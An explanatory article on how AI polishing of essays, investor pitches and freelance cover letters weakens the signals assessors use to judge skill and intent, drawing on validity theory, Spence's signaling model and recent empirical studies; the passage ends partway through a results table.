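# AI polishing of human work and the signals assessors lose

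## How assessors read skill and intent from finished work

Assessors (markers, recruiters, reviewers, moderators and anyone else who judges work) usually want to know something about whoever made the work. A teacher marks an essay partly to find out how well a student reasons, and a recruiter reads a cover letter for signs of ability and interest. Neither can observe those things directly, so both infer them from the finished page, including its mistakes. AI polishing means using an AI tool to correct, rephrase or tidy work that a person has already produced. It takes seconds, costs almost nothing, and removes many of the features assessors have relied on. As a result they often learn less about the author, though they sometimes learn more because the mistakes would have misled them.

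Two invented students, Ines and Callum, write about whether the Irish famine caused Britain to repeal the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. Ines, writing in her second language, says of the prime minister, "Peel already was cutting tariffs in 1842, so famine only give him the moment." Despite the poor grammar, this is good thinking, because she has noticed that Peel was cutting tariffs before the potato crop failed. Callum writes clean English, but his main point is that a million deaths in Ireland forced Peel to act, and he has missed that most of those people died after the repeal.

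Two students have a marker who gives half the credit for reasoning and half for language. Both students then tell an AI tool to fix only the English in their drafts. The marks below are invented.

| | Ines | Callum |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (same in both versions) | 70 | 54 |
| Language, own draft | 48 | 68 |
| Language, polished draft | 76 | 76 |
| Overall mark, own draft | 59 | 61 |
| Overall mark, polished draft | 73 | 65 |

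Callum leads by two marks before polishing and trails by eight afterwards.

### Polishing and generation

If the students had typed in the essay question and submitted the output, that would have been full generation, in which the tool supplies the substance as well as the wording. Polishing is easy to distinguish from full generation by definition but harder in practice. Suppose Callum asks the tool to "make my argument clearer". It might improve the prose and leave his mistake in place, or it might replace the million deaths with the crop failure of 1845, which did come before the repeal. That second edit would change one sentence and raise his reasoning mark, and he could honestly describe what he did as tidying.

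Test designers have tried to define what help AI may give. Gui (2026), in *When the Target Domain Changes*, sketches an English test with a built-in assistant that may explain vocabulary, flag incoherent passages and suggest revisions, but may not write thesis statements, invent evidence or produce final prose. Others sort AI use into levels. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positioning Generative Artificial Intelligence in STEM Assessment*, describe one such scheme, the AI Assessment Scale, whose revised levels are no AI, AI planning, AI collaboration, full AI and AI exploration. They complain that it gives teachers little help in choosing the level a particular task needs.

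Named categories are nonetheless common. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, found them in 31 of 55 policy documents from universities, publishers and sector bodies. The sample leans heavily towards the United Kingdom and Ansari coded it alone, with AI assistance, so the count describes only those 55 documents. Behaviour may also differ from the rules. The limited evidence Ansari gathered suggests that many students skip the declarations of AI use that their universities require.

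Researchers, like markers, have trouble separating AI polishing from AI generation. Many studies record only whether people used an AI tool or had access to one, so they measure the two together. When such a study finds that written work has become a worse guide to ability, some of the decline may come from people who wrote nothing themselves, and the effect of polishing alone could be much smaller.

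### Validity, and the step that polishing breaks

Whether Ines's new lead makes the marks better or worse depends on what the marker wants to conclude from them. Specialists in testing treat this as a question of validity. The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the ways people interpret scores and act on them. In this sense, validity applies to the meaning drawn from the Corn Laws essay's marks, not to the essay itself. For example, it would be invalid to conclude from 59 against 61 that Callum reasons slightly better than Ines. Messick used "score" broadly enough to include judgements of portfolios and work samples, so the idea also applies to cover letters and code.

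Messick named two ways for an interpretation to fail. In construct under-representation, an assessment leaves out important parts of the construct, the ability or quality the assessor wants to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Irrelevant difficulty pushes some people's scores too low. Messick's example, which is close to Ines's case, is a knowledge test on which people with limited English score lower than their knowledge deserves. Irrelevant easiness pushes scores too high.

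If the construct is historical reasoning, the language marks on the original drafts are construct-irrelevant variance, and they are large enough to put the weaker historian ahead. Once both students polish, language no longer separates them and the whole eight-mark gap comes from reasoning, so the comparison is more valid. This works only because both of them polished. If Callum polishes and Ines doesn't, Ines gets 59 and Callum gets 65, and the weaker historian's lead grows from two marks to six. Gui raises the same worry about tests that allow any AI tool, because candidates would differ in which tool they had and how well they could prompt it.

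Now suppose the assessment is meant to measure writing in English. The errors that were noise before become the evidence of how well each person writes. Callum is the better writer by 20 marks, but the polished drafts show no difference, and Ines gets the higher overall mark. Messick's nearest term for this is irrelevant easiness, which here comes from the tool.

So polishing the same two drafts repairs one inference and ruins another. Messick warned that deciding what counts as irrelevant is contentious. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it becomes relevant if the test is meant to measure the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards described. Many assessors have never had to make this decision. A history department that wants its graduates to think and write well could give one mark for both,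 as long as students did the thinking and writing themselves.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane offers a way to find exactly where an interpretation goes wrong. Kane treats it as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain the chain for people who test doctors on simulators. Applied to Ines's polished essay it runs like this:

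1. From performance to score. The marker reads the essay and gives it 73, assuming that the mark captures what matters in it.
2. From score to general ability. The marker takes 73 as a sign of how Ines would do on other essays of this kind. *If the claim concerns her unaided writing, polishing breaks the chain here.*
3. From general ability to real-world ability. An employer assumes that someone who writes good essays will write good reports.
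4. From real-world ability to a decision, such as a degree or a job offer.

The marker is right to give the essay 73, but the inference from the essay to Ines's ability fails. Gao and colleagues describe the problem in much the same way, saying that the work can still be observed but its link to the student's proficiency has become ambiguous. Others place the fault slightly differently. Cook and Hatala, using an older framework of Messick's, class cheating as a problem of "response process", which concerns whether the record reflects what the person did. *When Students Use AI* sorts ten threats to validity along a longer version of the chain, with a separate "explanation" step between generalising and extrapolating.

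Better training for markers won't help, since the marking was accurate. More essays written the same way won't help either, because even ten polished essays are a poor guide to what Ines writes alone. The assessor needs at least one observation made under different conditions.

Supervised tests supply that, but they have a drawback. As Gui points out, students outside an exam hall rarely write against the clock with no sources and no time to revise, so a timed essay under-represents academic writing by capturing only part of it. The third link adds a complication, because if Ines goes on to a job where everyone polishes everything, her polished essay may predict her reports better than her raw one would.

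### Cheating as one threat among several

Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity matters more than cheating* that discussion of AI in education has often focused too heavily on whether students are cheating. They begin by noting that the idea of cheating is unstable, because institutions tend to define it by lists of forbidden acts, and the lists disagree. Some scholars include reading a condensed study guide instead of the set text, and under a long enough list more than 90% of students count as cheats.

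They argue that cheating is harmful because it leads a university to certify an ability it has not established. Following earlier work by the philosopher M. Bouville, they reject two more common explanations. The first is that cheating gives an unfair advantage, which they say treats education as a race. The second is that it deprives the cheat of learning, but part-time jobs and hobbies also reduce students' learning and nobody punishes them. An assessment can also lead a university to certify ability wrongly if its format prevents some capable students from showing what they can do. They therefore treat cheating as one of several threats to validity, all of which need attention and money.

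Dawson and colleagues argue that AI use becomes unacceptable when it threatens validity. An assessment that relies on students avoiding AI but cannot stop them from using it is at fault itself, and is of little use for high-stakes decisions. Countermeasures must also be judged by whether they threaten validity. AI detectors, which estimate from style whether a text came from an AI, may catch some rule-breaking while giving assessors false confidence about everyone the software does not flag. When a student has worked in a way that makes the marker's judgement unreliable, withholding credit is an ordinary part of assessment and requires no finding of bad character.

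This argument is conceptual and isn't backed by data. Its main limit, which its proponents acknowledge, is that it assumes a standards-based system, where every student who meets the standard passes and one student's undeserved grade takes nothing directly from another. Recruiters and admissions officers instead rank people for a fixed number of places, so an undeserved high score takes a place from someone else. The unfairness objection, which Dawson and colleagues could set aside for degree courses, therefore applies fully to hiring and selective admissions.

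Putting validity first also forces a choice that used to be unnecessary: should an assessment measure what people can do with AI or without it? Universities have already begun redesigning exams and coursework around this. Ansari separates two kinds of task. A secure task establishes unaided ability and an open task establishes the quality of work that someone produces with the tools available, and Ansari's point is that these are different claims about a person. Gao and colleagues turn the choice into a procedure for teachers:

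- If the target is skill in working with AI, require AI, provided that the marker has some defensible way of scoring how the student used it. Otherwise constrain the tool.
- If the target is unaided knowledge, look for demands in the task that are peripheral to it, such as producing fluent language, formatting or routine calculation. A restricted tool can take those over.
- If nothing is peripheral, or the tool can't help without giving away the core reasoning, ban it.

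On this procedure Ines may polish her history essay and may not polish an English test.

Gui argues for collecting evidence of both unaided and AI-assisted English. Unaided English still matters because a writer needs enough of it to notice when a suggested revision has changed the meaning. But if students read, draft and revise with AI, a score for unaided English covers less and less of what they do at university. Gui calls this widening gap "AI-mediated construct drift" and offers it as a hypothesis still to be tested. In response, Gui proposes a test in which every candidate has the same limited assistant and the system logs every exchange. Gui notes that this raises a fairness problem, because only international students have to sit English tests, so they alone would have to prove that they can work well with AI.

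Measuring people's ability to use AI is also difficult in practice. Gao and colleagues give the example of a task based on a physics diagram of a remora, a fish that clings to larger fish by suction. They chose it partly because GPT-5 and other leading systems of the time tended to get it partly wrong, which gave students something to correct. A task that depends on the tool's mistakes doesn't stay useful for long when the tools improve every few months.

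The polished essay is poor evidence whether the assessor wants to measure unaided writing or skilled use of AI. It mixes Ines's work with the tool's. Most of her skill in using AI lies in choosing which suggestions to accept and which to reject, and the finished essay contains almost no trace of those choices.

### Signals that work because they cost something

A marker reads an essay as a sample of what the student can do. Recruiters often read a cover letter that way too, but also as proof that the applicant made an effort. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how effort can be informative even if it produces nothing useful.

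Suppose a good letter takes an able applicant one hour to write and a weaker applicant four, and the better chance of a job is worth two hours of effort to either of them. The able applicant will write the letter, and the weaker one won't because it would take two hours more than it is worth. An employer who receives a good letter can therefore safely conclude that its author is able.

Now an AI tool cuts the able applicant's writing time to three minutes and the weaker applicant's to twelve. Sending the letter gains each of them the equivalent of well over an hour and a half, so both send it, and the employer can no longer tell them apart. The letter still takes the weaker applicant four times as long, which meets Spence's best-known condition, that a signal must take less effort for more capable people. But Spence was clear that this condition is necessary and not sufficient. The reward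 must also fall between the values of the two applicants' effort, and here it is far greater than both.

The original model uses wages and education. Less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer, and *y* units of education cost them *y*. More productive workers are worth 2, and the same education costs them *y*/2. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get *y\** units if 1 > 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must exceed 1. More productive workers will if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this model doesn't make anyone more productive.

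If a tool divides both groups' costs by twenty, the same algebra puts the threshold between 20 and 40. An employer could in principle restore the signal by demanding twenty times as much of it. That may be possible for some work, such as a programming portfolio, but a one-page letter can't be made twenty times better. Spence covers this situation too. If people can buy education only in lumps of one unit or three, no threshold separates the groups, because one unit is too little to deter the less productive group and three are too many to be worthwhile for the more productive group.

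In Spence's account, employers observe how their recruits perform and revise their beliefs before the next round of hiring, so they eventually find out that weak applicants are sending good letters too. Suppose half of all applicants are able. A good letter then indicates an even chance of ability, and its value to the sender drops from two hours to one, as long as employers still read a bad letter as proof of weakness. One hour is still far more than the twelve minutes a good letter takes, so everybody keeps sending them. Spence also described this outcome, in which a stable job requirement conveys no information but no individual applicant can safely ignore it.

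How much employers lose depends on which ability the signal's cost reflected. Spence notes that this cost can vary with one kind of ability and not another. If Ines applies for a laboratory job, a fluent letter might take her four hours however good a chemist she is, so employers who relied on the letter before AI would have misjudged her. Spence also separates signals, which people can change at a cost, from fixed indices such as age, sex and race. When a signal stops sorting applicants, employers can still see the indices, which is a reason to watch what they use instead.

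Spence's numbers are illustrative, and the model does not estimate how much employers learned from real letters. It also treats a letter as either good or absent. Real letters vary in quality, so the loss of information depends on whether AI improves the letters of able applicants more or less than those of weaker ones. Economists have since modelled this relationship formally.

### Slips, ignorance, carelessness and deception

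Errors take no extra effort to make. They remain in finished work when the author did not see a problem, did not think it worth fixing, or wanted it there. A reader can therefore use them as evidence of both skill, meaning what the author can do, and intent, meaning what the author was trying to do and whether they believed what they wrote.

Suppose Callum's essay dates the repeal of the Corn Laws to 1864 instead of 1846. If the right date appears everywhere else, he has swapped two digits, and an assessor learns almost nothing about him from the slip. If 1864 recurs, and he explains the repeal by the effect of the American Civil War on grain shipments, he doesn't know the period. If the essay has 1864 on one page and 1848 on another, with footnotes to the wrong chapters, he probably didn't reread it. If he leaves a "not" out of a quotation from Peel, so that it now supports his thesis, the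 assessor starts to wonder whether he did it on purpose.

A single error doesn't settle whether an author was careless or dishonest. Assessors consider whether a mistake recurs, how easily the author could have caught it, and, most importantly, whether it helps or hurts the author's case. Careless mistakes do some of each, so a set of mistakes that all help the author needs another explanation.

Polishing removes some of these signals and leaves others. A tool that corrects 1864 to 1846 throughout removes the evidence a reader could use to tell whether the error came from a slip, ignorance or carelessness. The doctored quotation probably survives, because a tool asked to tidy prose is unlikely to check Peel's words against a source. A reader of the messy draft might have put the missing "not" down to general sloppiness, but in the polished essay it looks deliberate. Polishing can therefore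 make an honest but careless student look more suspicious. It also gives a dishonest student the credibility that readers tend to attach to careful work.

The tool can also introduce claims that the author never intended. Ines writes that the famine "may have hastened" the repeal. The polished version shortens this to "hastened", which reads better but makes a claim she had deliberately avoided. A marker who checks it will conclude that she overstates her evidence.

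Dawson and colleagues would say that markers can largely set aside the question of intent. An accusation of cheating assumes intent, whereas validity requires only that the marker know what the student can do. This is useful in a classroom, but it doesn't help assessors who have to judge intent, such as a misconduct panel, a forum moderator facing a possible spammer, or a bank customer reading an email supposedly from the bank. These assessors have to infer whether someone meant to mislead them, and typing errors used to provide some of the evidence.

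## Pitches to employers and investors rewritten with ChatGPT

Polishing put Ines and Callum in the right order because it raised her mark by 14 and his by 4. If the gains had been reversed, Callum would have finished 12 marks ahead of Ines, the better historian.

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, built a model around this comparison and tested it on people who wrote short pitches to employers and investors, then rewrote them with ChatGPT. The most important quantity in the model is the skill–boost covariance, which is positive if AI improves skilled writers' work more than other people's, negative if it improves their work less, and zero if skill and gain are unrelated.

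### How the model works

In Spence's numerical example, employers ask only whether a signal reaches a threshold. Here the assessor responds to every difference in a pitch's quality, *s*, which is a sum:

s = a + e_n + G·e_g + ε

The assessor sees only *s*. The other symbols are:

- *a*, the writer's effort, which costs the writer a²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last
- e_n, the writer's skill, which is what the assessor wants to know
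- *G*, which is 1 in a world where everyone has AI tools and 0 in a world where nobody does
- e_g, the boost that AI gives this particular writer's pitch
- ε, luck, such as a good or bad day

Skill varies across writers with variance σ_n², the boost with variance σ_g² and luck with variance σ_ε². Skill and the boost have covariance σ_ng. The assessor knows these figures and the averages, but not any individual's skill or boost.

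A writer earns a fixed share, *r*, of whatever skill the assessor credits them with, so everyone has a reason to try to look skilled. Their effort doesn't fool anybody, though. An extra unit of effort pays every writer equally, so they all put in the same amount, and the assessor can work out that amount and allow for it. The assessor's belief about the writer's skill is then

belief = average skill + π × (s − expected s)

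The bracket is the surprise, meaning how much better the pitch is than the one an average writer would send. The weight π sets how far the surprise moves the assessor's estimate:

π = (σ_n² + G·σ_ng) / (σ_n² + 2G·σ_ng + G·σ_g² + σ_ε²)

The top of the fraction is the covariance between skill and pitch quality, and the bottom is the variance of pitch quality.

Cowgill and colleagues measure screening accuracy by the assessor's average loss: the squared gap between belief and true skill, averaged over all writers. It comes to

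loss = (1 − ρ²)σ_n²

where ρ is the correlation between skill and pitch quality, so that

ρ² = (σ_n² + G·σ_ng)² / (σ_n² × variance of pitch quality)

An assessor who never saw a pitch would have to assume that everyone had average skill, and the loss would be σ_n². The loss would be zero if pitches reflected skill perfectly.

### A worked example

Cowgill and colleagues illustrate the model with a variance of 1 for skill, 1 for luck and 2 for the AI boost. Without AI, ρ² = 1² / (1 × 2) = 0.50, so the loss is 0.50 and reading the pitch removes half of the assessor's uncertainty. With AI, and writing *c* for the skill–boost covariance,

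ρ² = (1 + c)² / (1 + 2c + 2 + 1) = (1 + c)² / (4 + 2c)

| | Variance of pitch quality | Weight π | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI, covariance −1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| AI, covariance 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| AI, covariance 0.62 | 5.24 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| AI, covariance 1 | 6.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At a covariance of −1, AI cancels the advantage that skilled writers had, and the assessor gains nothing by reading the pitches. At zero, AI favours neither strong nor weak writers, but the loss is still 50% larger than without AI, because people differ in how well they get good text out of the tool, and those differences add noise unrelated to skill.

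AI helps the assessor when ρ² exceeds the 0.50 it had without AI:

(1 + c)² / (4 + 2c) > 1/2

2 + 4c + 2c² > 4 + 2c

c² + c − 1 > 0

This holds when *c* is above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. So it isn't enough for skilled writers to gain slightly more than others. At a covariance of 0.3 they gain more, but the loss is still 0.63.

The inequality also holds when *c* is below −1.62. Cowgill and colleagues explain that if AI helped weak writers enough, assessors could recognise experts by their worse pitches. They doubt this happens much, and it can't happen in their example, because variances of 1 and 2 don't allow a covariance below −√2, or about −1.41. In general, the boost's standard deviation would have to be at least twice that of skill, so that AI reversed the ranking of pitches.

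In the table, at a covariance of 1, the assessor learns more than before AI but gives each extra point of quality a weight of only 0.33, down from 0.50. Each point is weaker evidence, but the assessor learns more because pitches now differ by many more points. Effort in the model equals *r* times π, so writers also put less work into their pitches than they did without AI.

When the covariance is zero, the loss grows as the boost becomes more uneven, rising from 0.75 to 0.90 if the boost's variance rises from 2 to 8. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study this situation in a different model, in which employers also see credentials and work history. They assume that among applicants with the same credentials, skill at polishing is unrelated to skill at the job. Their example is surgeons, whose skill at improving a résumé with AI need not be related to their skill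 at surgery. In their model, as polishing skill varies more among applicants, the value of application materials shrinks towards zero under any hiring rule, and the best rule approaches hiring on credentials alone.

While the spread is still limited, Qian and Yu find that employers can recover most of the remaining value with two tracks. They hire people with strong credentials without asking for a pitch, and let some of the others qualify by writing an exceptionally good one. This works because polishing skill has an upper limit, so an employer can set the bar too high for even the best polishers to reach unless they are also good at the job.

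### Better pitches, and more or less similar ones

Cowgill and colleagues also calculate that AI changes the average pitch by the average boost plus *r* times the change in π. The boost raises quality, but if assessors trust pitches less, writers put in less effort, which lowers quality. If the average boost is at least *r*, AI improves the average pitch unless the skill–boost covariance falls below a negative cut-off. In the worked example, the covariance can't fall that low, so the average pitch always improves, even in the rows of the table where assessors learn less from pitches.

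The variance of pitch quality changes by 2σ_ng + σ_g². AI therefore makes pitches more alike in quality only if the covariance σ_ng is below −σ_g²/2, which is −1 in the example. Above that threshold, it makes them more varied. In this model, AI can make everybody's prose more alike, as many writers worry it will, only if it helps weaker writers a good deal more than stronger ones.

However, how much pitches vary is a poor guide to how much assessors can learn from them. Between −1 and 0.62 in the example, pitches become more varied but less informative, because much of the new variety reflects how well people use the tool.

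As evidence that a large positive covariance is possible, Cowgill and colleagues cite an informal demonstration by the science presenter Cleo Abram, which compared only her and a trained artist. Each made pictures with and without DALL·E, an image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results without knowing who had made them. Both did better with DALL·E, but the artist improved much more, partly because the artist could describe techniques and refer to art history in the instructions.

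### The experiment

In spring and summer 2023, Cowgill and colleagues recruited 343 writers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About half played job applicants and had worked in either data science or management consulting, but not both. The rest were entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education. Each person wrote one pitch of 500 to 1,500 characters for their own field and another for the field they didn't know, where the researchers told them to make their real experience sound as relevant as they could. Everyone then revised both pitches with access to ChatGPT, which made four pitches per person.

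The researchers knew whether each pitch was expert because Prolific keeps records of its members' occupations and industries. A retailer's retail pitch counted as expert, and the same person's education pitch did not. "Expertise" here means having worked in a field, which is a looser standard than being good at it. In a follow-up survey, participants in the education part of the study reported nearly four more years of work in education than the others, and the gaps for the other fields ranged from about three to five years.

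Another 801 people, with experience of hiring or investing in the relevant field, assessed the pitches. Each read eight chosen at random, and the screen showed whether ChatGPT had helped with each one. They estimated the chance that the writer had worked in the field, choosing from five bands of 20 percentage points, and rated the pitch from 1 to 5. They also said how much they would pay, up to $100, for a background investigation of an applicant or market research on a business idea. In total they made 6,440 evaluations.

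### What assessors lost

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Variance of ratings | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Average estimated chance that the writer was an expert | 45% | 45% |
| Assessors' uncertainty, p(1 − p) | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Average squared error | 0.304 | 0.307 |
| Average offer for a further check | $37.27 | $39.37 |

Measured by a readability formula, revising with ChatGPT raised the pitches from the level of a student finishing high school to that of a student finishing college. Ratings rose by only 4–6%, presumably because employers and investors want more than sophisticated sentences. Assessors thought 45% of writers were experts, with or without ChatGPT, when the true figure was about half, so on average they discounted the better pitches correctly.

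Cowgill and colleagues' main result is that ChatGPT increased assessors' errors in telling which writers were experts by 4–9%, with no clear difference between employers and investors. The 4% is the rise in assessors' uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), where *p* is the chance they gave that a writer was an expert. This measure is largest when they answer 50%. The 9% is the rise in squared error on a logarithmic scale. On the ordinary scale, squared error rose by about 1%, which Cowgill and colleagues can't distinguish from no change.

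The logarithm matters because it gives most weight to small errors. Assessors chose the band nearest the truth in 22% of estimates without ChatGPT and 19% with it. The share of estimates that were badly wrong also fell, from 17% to 16%. Assessors' estimates moved towards the middle, so fewer were confidently right and slightly fewer were confidently wrong.

The rise in assessors' uncertainty may have been sensible, because they were overconfident. In the model, assessors use the evidence as well as anyone could, so their uncertainty equals their average error. The real assessors' squared errors averaged about 0.30, while their stated uncertainty implied 0.17. Becoming more uncertain brought their confidence slightly closer to their accuracy. Anyone who answered 50% for every pitch would have had an average squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the assessors' in both conditions.

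Cowgill and colleagues' counts imply that, when pitches were written without ChatGPT, assessors gave experts a 47.2% chance of being experts and non-experts a 42.4% chance, a gap of 4.9 points. With ChatGPT, the gap was 3.0 points. The pitches therefore told assessors very little about expertise even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have removed more than a third of that information, or none of it, since a rough calculation suggests that a fall of this size would occur by chance about one time in six.

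Cowgill made a similar point in a podcast episode named after the paper, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, when the economists Benzell and Fradkin asked him how to interpret the 4–9%. He said that the number seems small to people who expect an information apocalypse, and that there wasn't much information to lose because hiring is hard.

Assessors also said they would pay $2.10 more for a further check when ChatGPT had helped with a pitch, or $2.40 more after adjusting for differences between writers and between assessors. This 6–9% increase is consistent with their trusting the pitches less, though the question was hypothetical. In a follow-up survey, people with hiring experience most often preferred an interview as the check, and those with investing experience preferred market research. The candidate's or founder's background was also a common choice. Cowgill and colleagues worry that this could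 lead assessors to rely on race, gender or geography, much as some employers did after American laws stopped them asking applicants about criminal records.

### Who gained more from ChatGPT

Cowgill and colleagues compared ratings of the same writer's pitch for the same field before and after ChatGPT, then estimated the covariance between expertise and improvement. The covariance was −0.012 (p = 0.072), which is weak evidence that non-experts gained more.

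The covariance looks tiny partly because of its units. Expertise is either 0 or 1 and the two groups are equally common, so the covariance is a quarter of the difference between the groups' average gains. Multiplying by four shows that experts gained about 0.05 points less than non-experts on the five-point scale. This agrees with the separate ratings, in which experts' pitches scored 0.18 points above non-experts' without ChatGPT and 0.13 points above with it. The estimate uses 16,089 pairs, but these reuse the work of only 343 writers. Cowgill and colleagues report that they bootstrapped the standard error, which means recalculating the result on many random resamples. They don't say whether they allowed for this overlap, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

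A covariance of −0.012 can't explain why the ratings became more alike. In the model, AI narrows the spread only by helping weaker writers more, and a covariance of that size could lower the variance of ratings by at most 0.024. The variance fell by 0.14, so most of the narrowing must come from something the model holds fixed, such as ChatGPT evening out the prose of people with the same expertise. That change alone should have made experts easier to spot, as it did when polishing removed the language marks that separated Ines from Callum. Experts did not become easier to spot on average, perhaps because the pitches also lost some useful differences.

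Whether experts gained more than non-experts from ChatGPT depended on the writer's country. For writers in English-speaking countries, the covariance was −0.034, and experts gained about 0.14 points less than non-experts. For writers elsewhere, in countries such as France, Mexico, Poland and South Korea, it was +0.056, and experts gained about 0.22 points more. Both covariances were statistically significant. On the logarithmic scale, ChatGPT raised assessors' squared error by roughly 18% for the English-speaking group and lowered it by roughly 16% for the other group.

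Cowgill and colleagues had predicted this. They argued that someone with limited English needs some knowledge of a field to get a good pitch from ChatGPT, because they have to know the right terms, ask follow-up questions and notice invented details. A native speaker with no retail experience, by contrast, can keep prompting ChatGPT until the pitch sounds like a retailer's.

Their evidence for this explanation is thin. They asked a language model whether each writer's two versions focused on different subjects, and found that experts outside the English-speaking countries changed subject more often than non-experts there. But only 93 of the 343 writers came from outside those countries, and the percentages amount to about five expert pitches and one non-expert pitch that changed subject.

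The reversal also has weak points. Assessors became more accurate about these writers but no more certain. The writers' ratings also rose less than other people's, whereas under the model we would expect a larger rise where experts benefit most. When Cowgill and colleagues kept only the pitches each assessor read before first switching between ChatGPT and unaided work, the difference between the two groups of countries was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. The experiment supports the plausible idea that polishing can help assessors judge people writing in a second language, but 93 writers is a small sample.

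### How far the results carry

The participants earned about $12 an hour. Fradkin argued in the interview that no real expert in data science would work for that, and that the study is best seen as a proof of concept whose exact figures shouldn't be applied to real investors. Cowgill agreed that it is a proof of concept, but replied that the theory needs only some people to know more than others, which the survey of participants' experience supports. They disagreed more about whether written pitches matter. Fradkin thought that investors don't decide from a document alone. Cowgill pointed out that most start-ups fail at the stage where an investor has seen only text. Fradkin answered that start-ups near the borderline at that stage would rarely have got the money anyway.

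The experiment used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and the instructions explained how to open a free account for anyone who had never used it. Later systems can give far more convincing detail about an industry, so an outsider today probably needs less skill to sound like an insider. That could lower the covariance, but experts may also have learned to use the tools better, which could raise it. An experiment from 2023 can't show which effect is larger.

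The experiment also did not isolate polishing. The researchers suggested that writers either paste their draft into ChatGPT and ask for improvements, or ask for a whole new pitch and edit it. ChatGPT changed the topics of some pitches as well as the wording. For example, it reduced the amount of text about specialised training in the education pitches. Cowgill and colleagues say they can't separate better expression from new knowledge.

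Every writer produced the unaided draft first and the ChatGPT version second. No comparison group revised without AI, so some of the improvement may come from making a second attempt. This could also affect the covariance, because people who have just improvised a pitch for an unfamiliar field may have more to gain from trying again.

The on-screen labels are another departure from ordinary hiring, where recruiters rarely know who used AI. Cowgill defended them by arguing that everyone will eventually have access to AI, and assessors will know it. Until then, recruiters may give too much credit to polished letters or unfairly suspect careful writers, and the experiment can't measure either mistake. The labels may also have influenced the ratings. Cowgill told Benzell and Fradkin that the team had asked how good a pitch was, not how convincing, but the scale in the investors' instructions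 ran from "not convincing at all" to "very convincing". Assessors may therefore have rated a pitch lower because of its ChatGPT label, whereas *s* in the model is quality before any such reduction.

Seeing both kinds of pitch could have exaggerated the contrast between them. Cowgill and colleagues also analysed only the 1,636 evaluations made before each assessor first switched from one kind to the other. Uncertainty still rose, by about 7%, but the rise in squared error was no longer statistically significant, even on the logarithmic scale. The journal version, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* in *Management Science*, corrects the key to the significance stars. Under the corrected key, the 9% result is significant at the usual 5% level. After adjustment for differences between writers and assessors, it falls to 8% and is significant only at the 10% level.

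People can also change the covariance. Cowgill suggested in the interview that it is often negative because good candidates already score close to a test's maximum, so AI mainly raises the scores of the others. Fradkin gave a take-home data analysis as an example of a task with more room at the top, where a skilled analyst with AI might do far better than other candidates.

AI companies can also design products that help weak applicants pass as strong or help strong applicants show their ability. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models that choice. When work samples fully reveal ability, a profitable provider sells to stronger applicants and charges them for the effort the product saves. When strong and weak applicants submit the same work, the weaker ones buy the assistance and the stronger ones write without it.

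Employers with real jobs to fill had no labels to rely on, and they responded to AI-written letters much more strongly than participants in this experiment did. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that on a large freelance marketplace, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52% once some workers had an AI letter-writing tool.

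## Cover letters on a freelance marketplace and in corporate recruitment

The freelance marketplace is Freelancer.com, where people post small jobs such as building a website and freelancers around the world apply. An application consists of a bid, which is the freelancer's asking price, and a written proposal that serves as a short cover letter. Before ChatGPT, proposals for coding jobs averaged 89 words. In half of the applications with usable timings, the freelancer clicked to apply less than 45 seconds after first viewing the job post.

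In April 2023 the site added a tool that writes a cover letter from the job post and the freelancer's profile with one click, rather than polishing the freelancer's own draft. Freelancers could edit these letters, but Cui and colleagues found that they sent more than three-quarters of them within a minute of clicking. Employers could not see which letters came from the tool.

### What a tailored proposal was worth

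Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They measured effort as the time between a freelancer first opening the job post and applying.

A language model measured tailoring by answering nine questions about each proposal and scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions are about the particular job, for example whether the freelancer has read the details of the post and understands what the employer wants. The other four cover qualities that would help with any job, such as clear English and a professional tone. The job-specific scores count double, and they drop to zero if the proposal is almost identical to another by the same freelancer. The final scale runs from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close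 to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

Galdin and Silbert estimated how employers weighed tailoring against price, controlling for each freelancer's reputation, country and how quickly they found the job. Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of winning the job as much as cutting the bid by $26 did. The average bid was about $149.

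Employers seem to have valued only part of what the score measures. When Galdin and Silbert separated the job-specific questions from the general ones, employers would pay more for a high score on the job-specific questions, but the value of the general ones was indistinguishable from zero. Polishing mainly improves answers to the general questions, so on this evidence a freelancer who corrected the English in a generic proposal would have gained little.

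Galdin and Silbert argue that proposals were useful to employers because they signalled a coder's effort. The same freelancer wrote more tailored proposals when spending longer on them, and freelancers who spent longer did better work once hired. Doubling the time spent on a proposal was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating.

However, tailored proposals were only weakly linked to good work. Among the 8,185 hired freelancers in this comparison, tailoring alone explained about 1% of the variation in who finished with five stars. It might explain more among all applicants, because freelancers hired despite careless proposals probably had other strengths that the employer could see.

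### What changed after ChatGPT

| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
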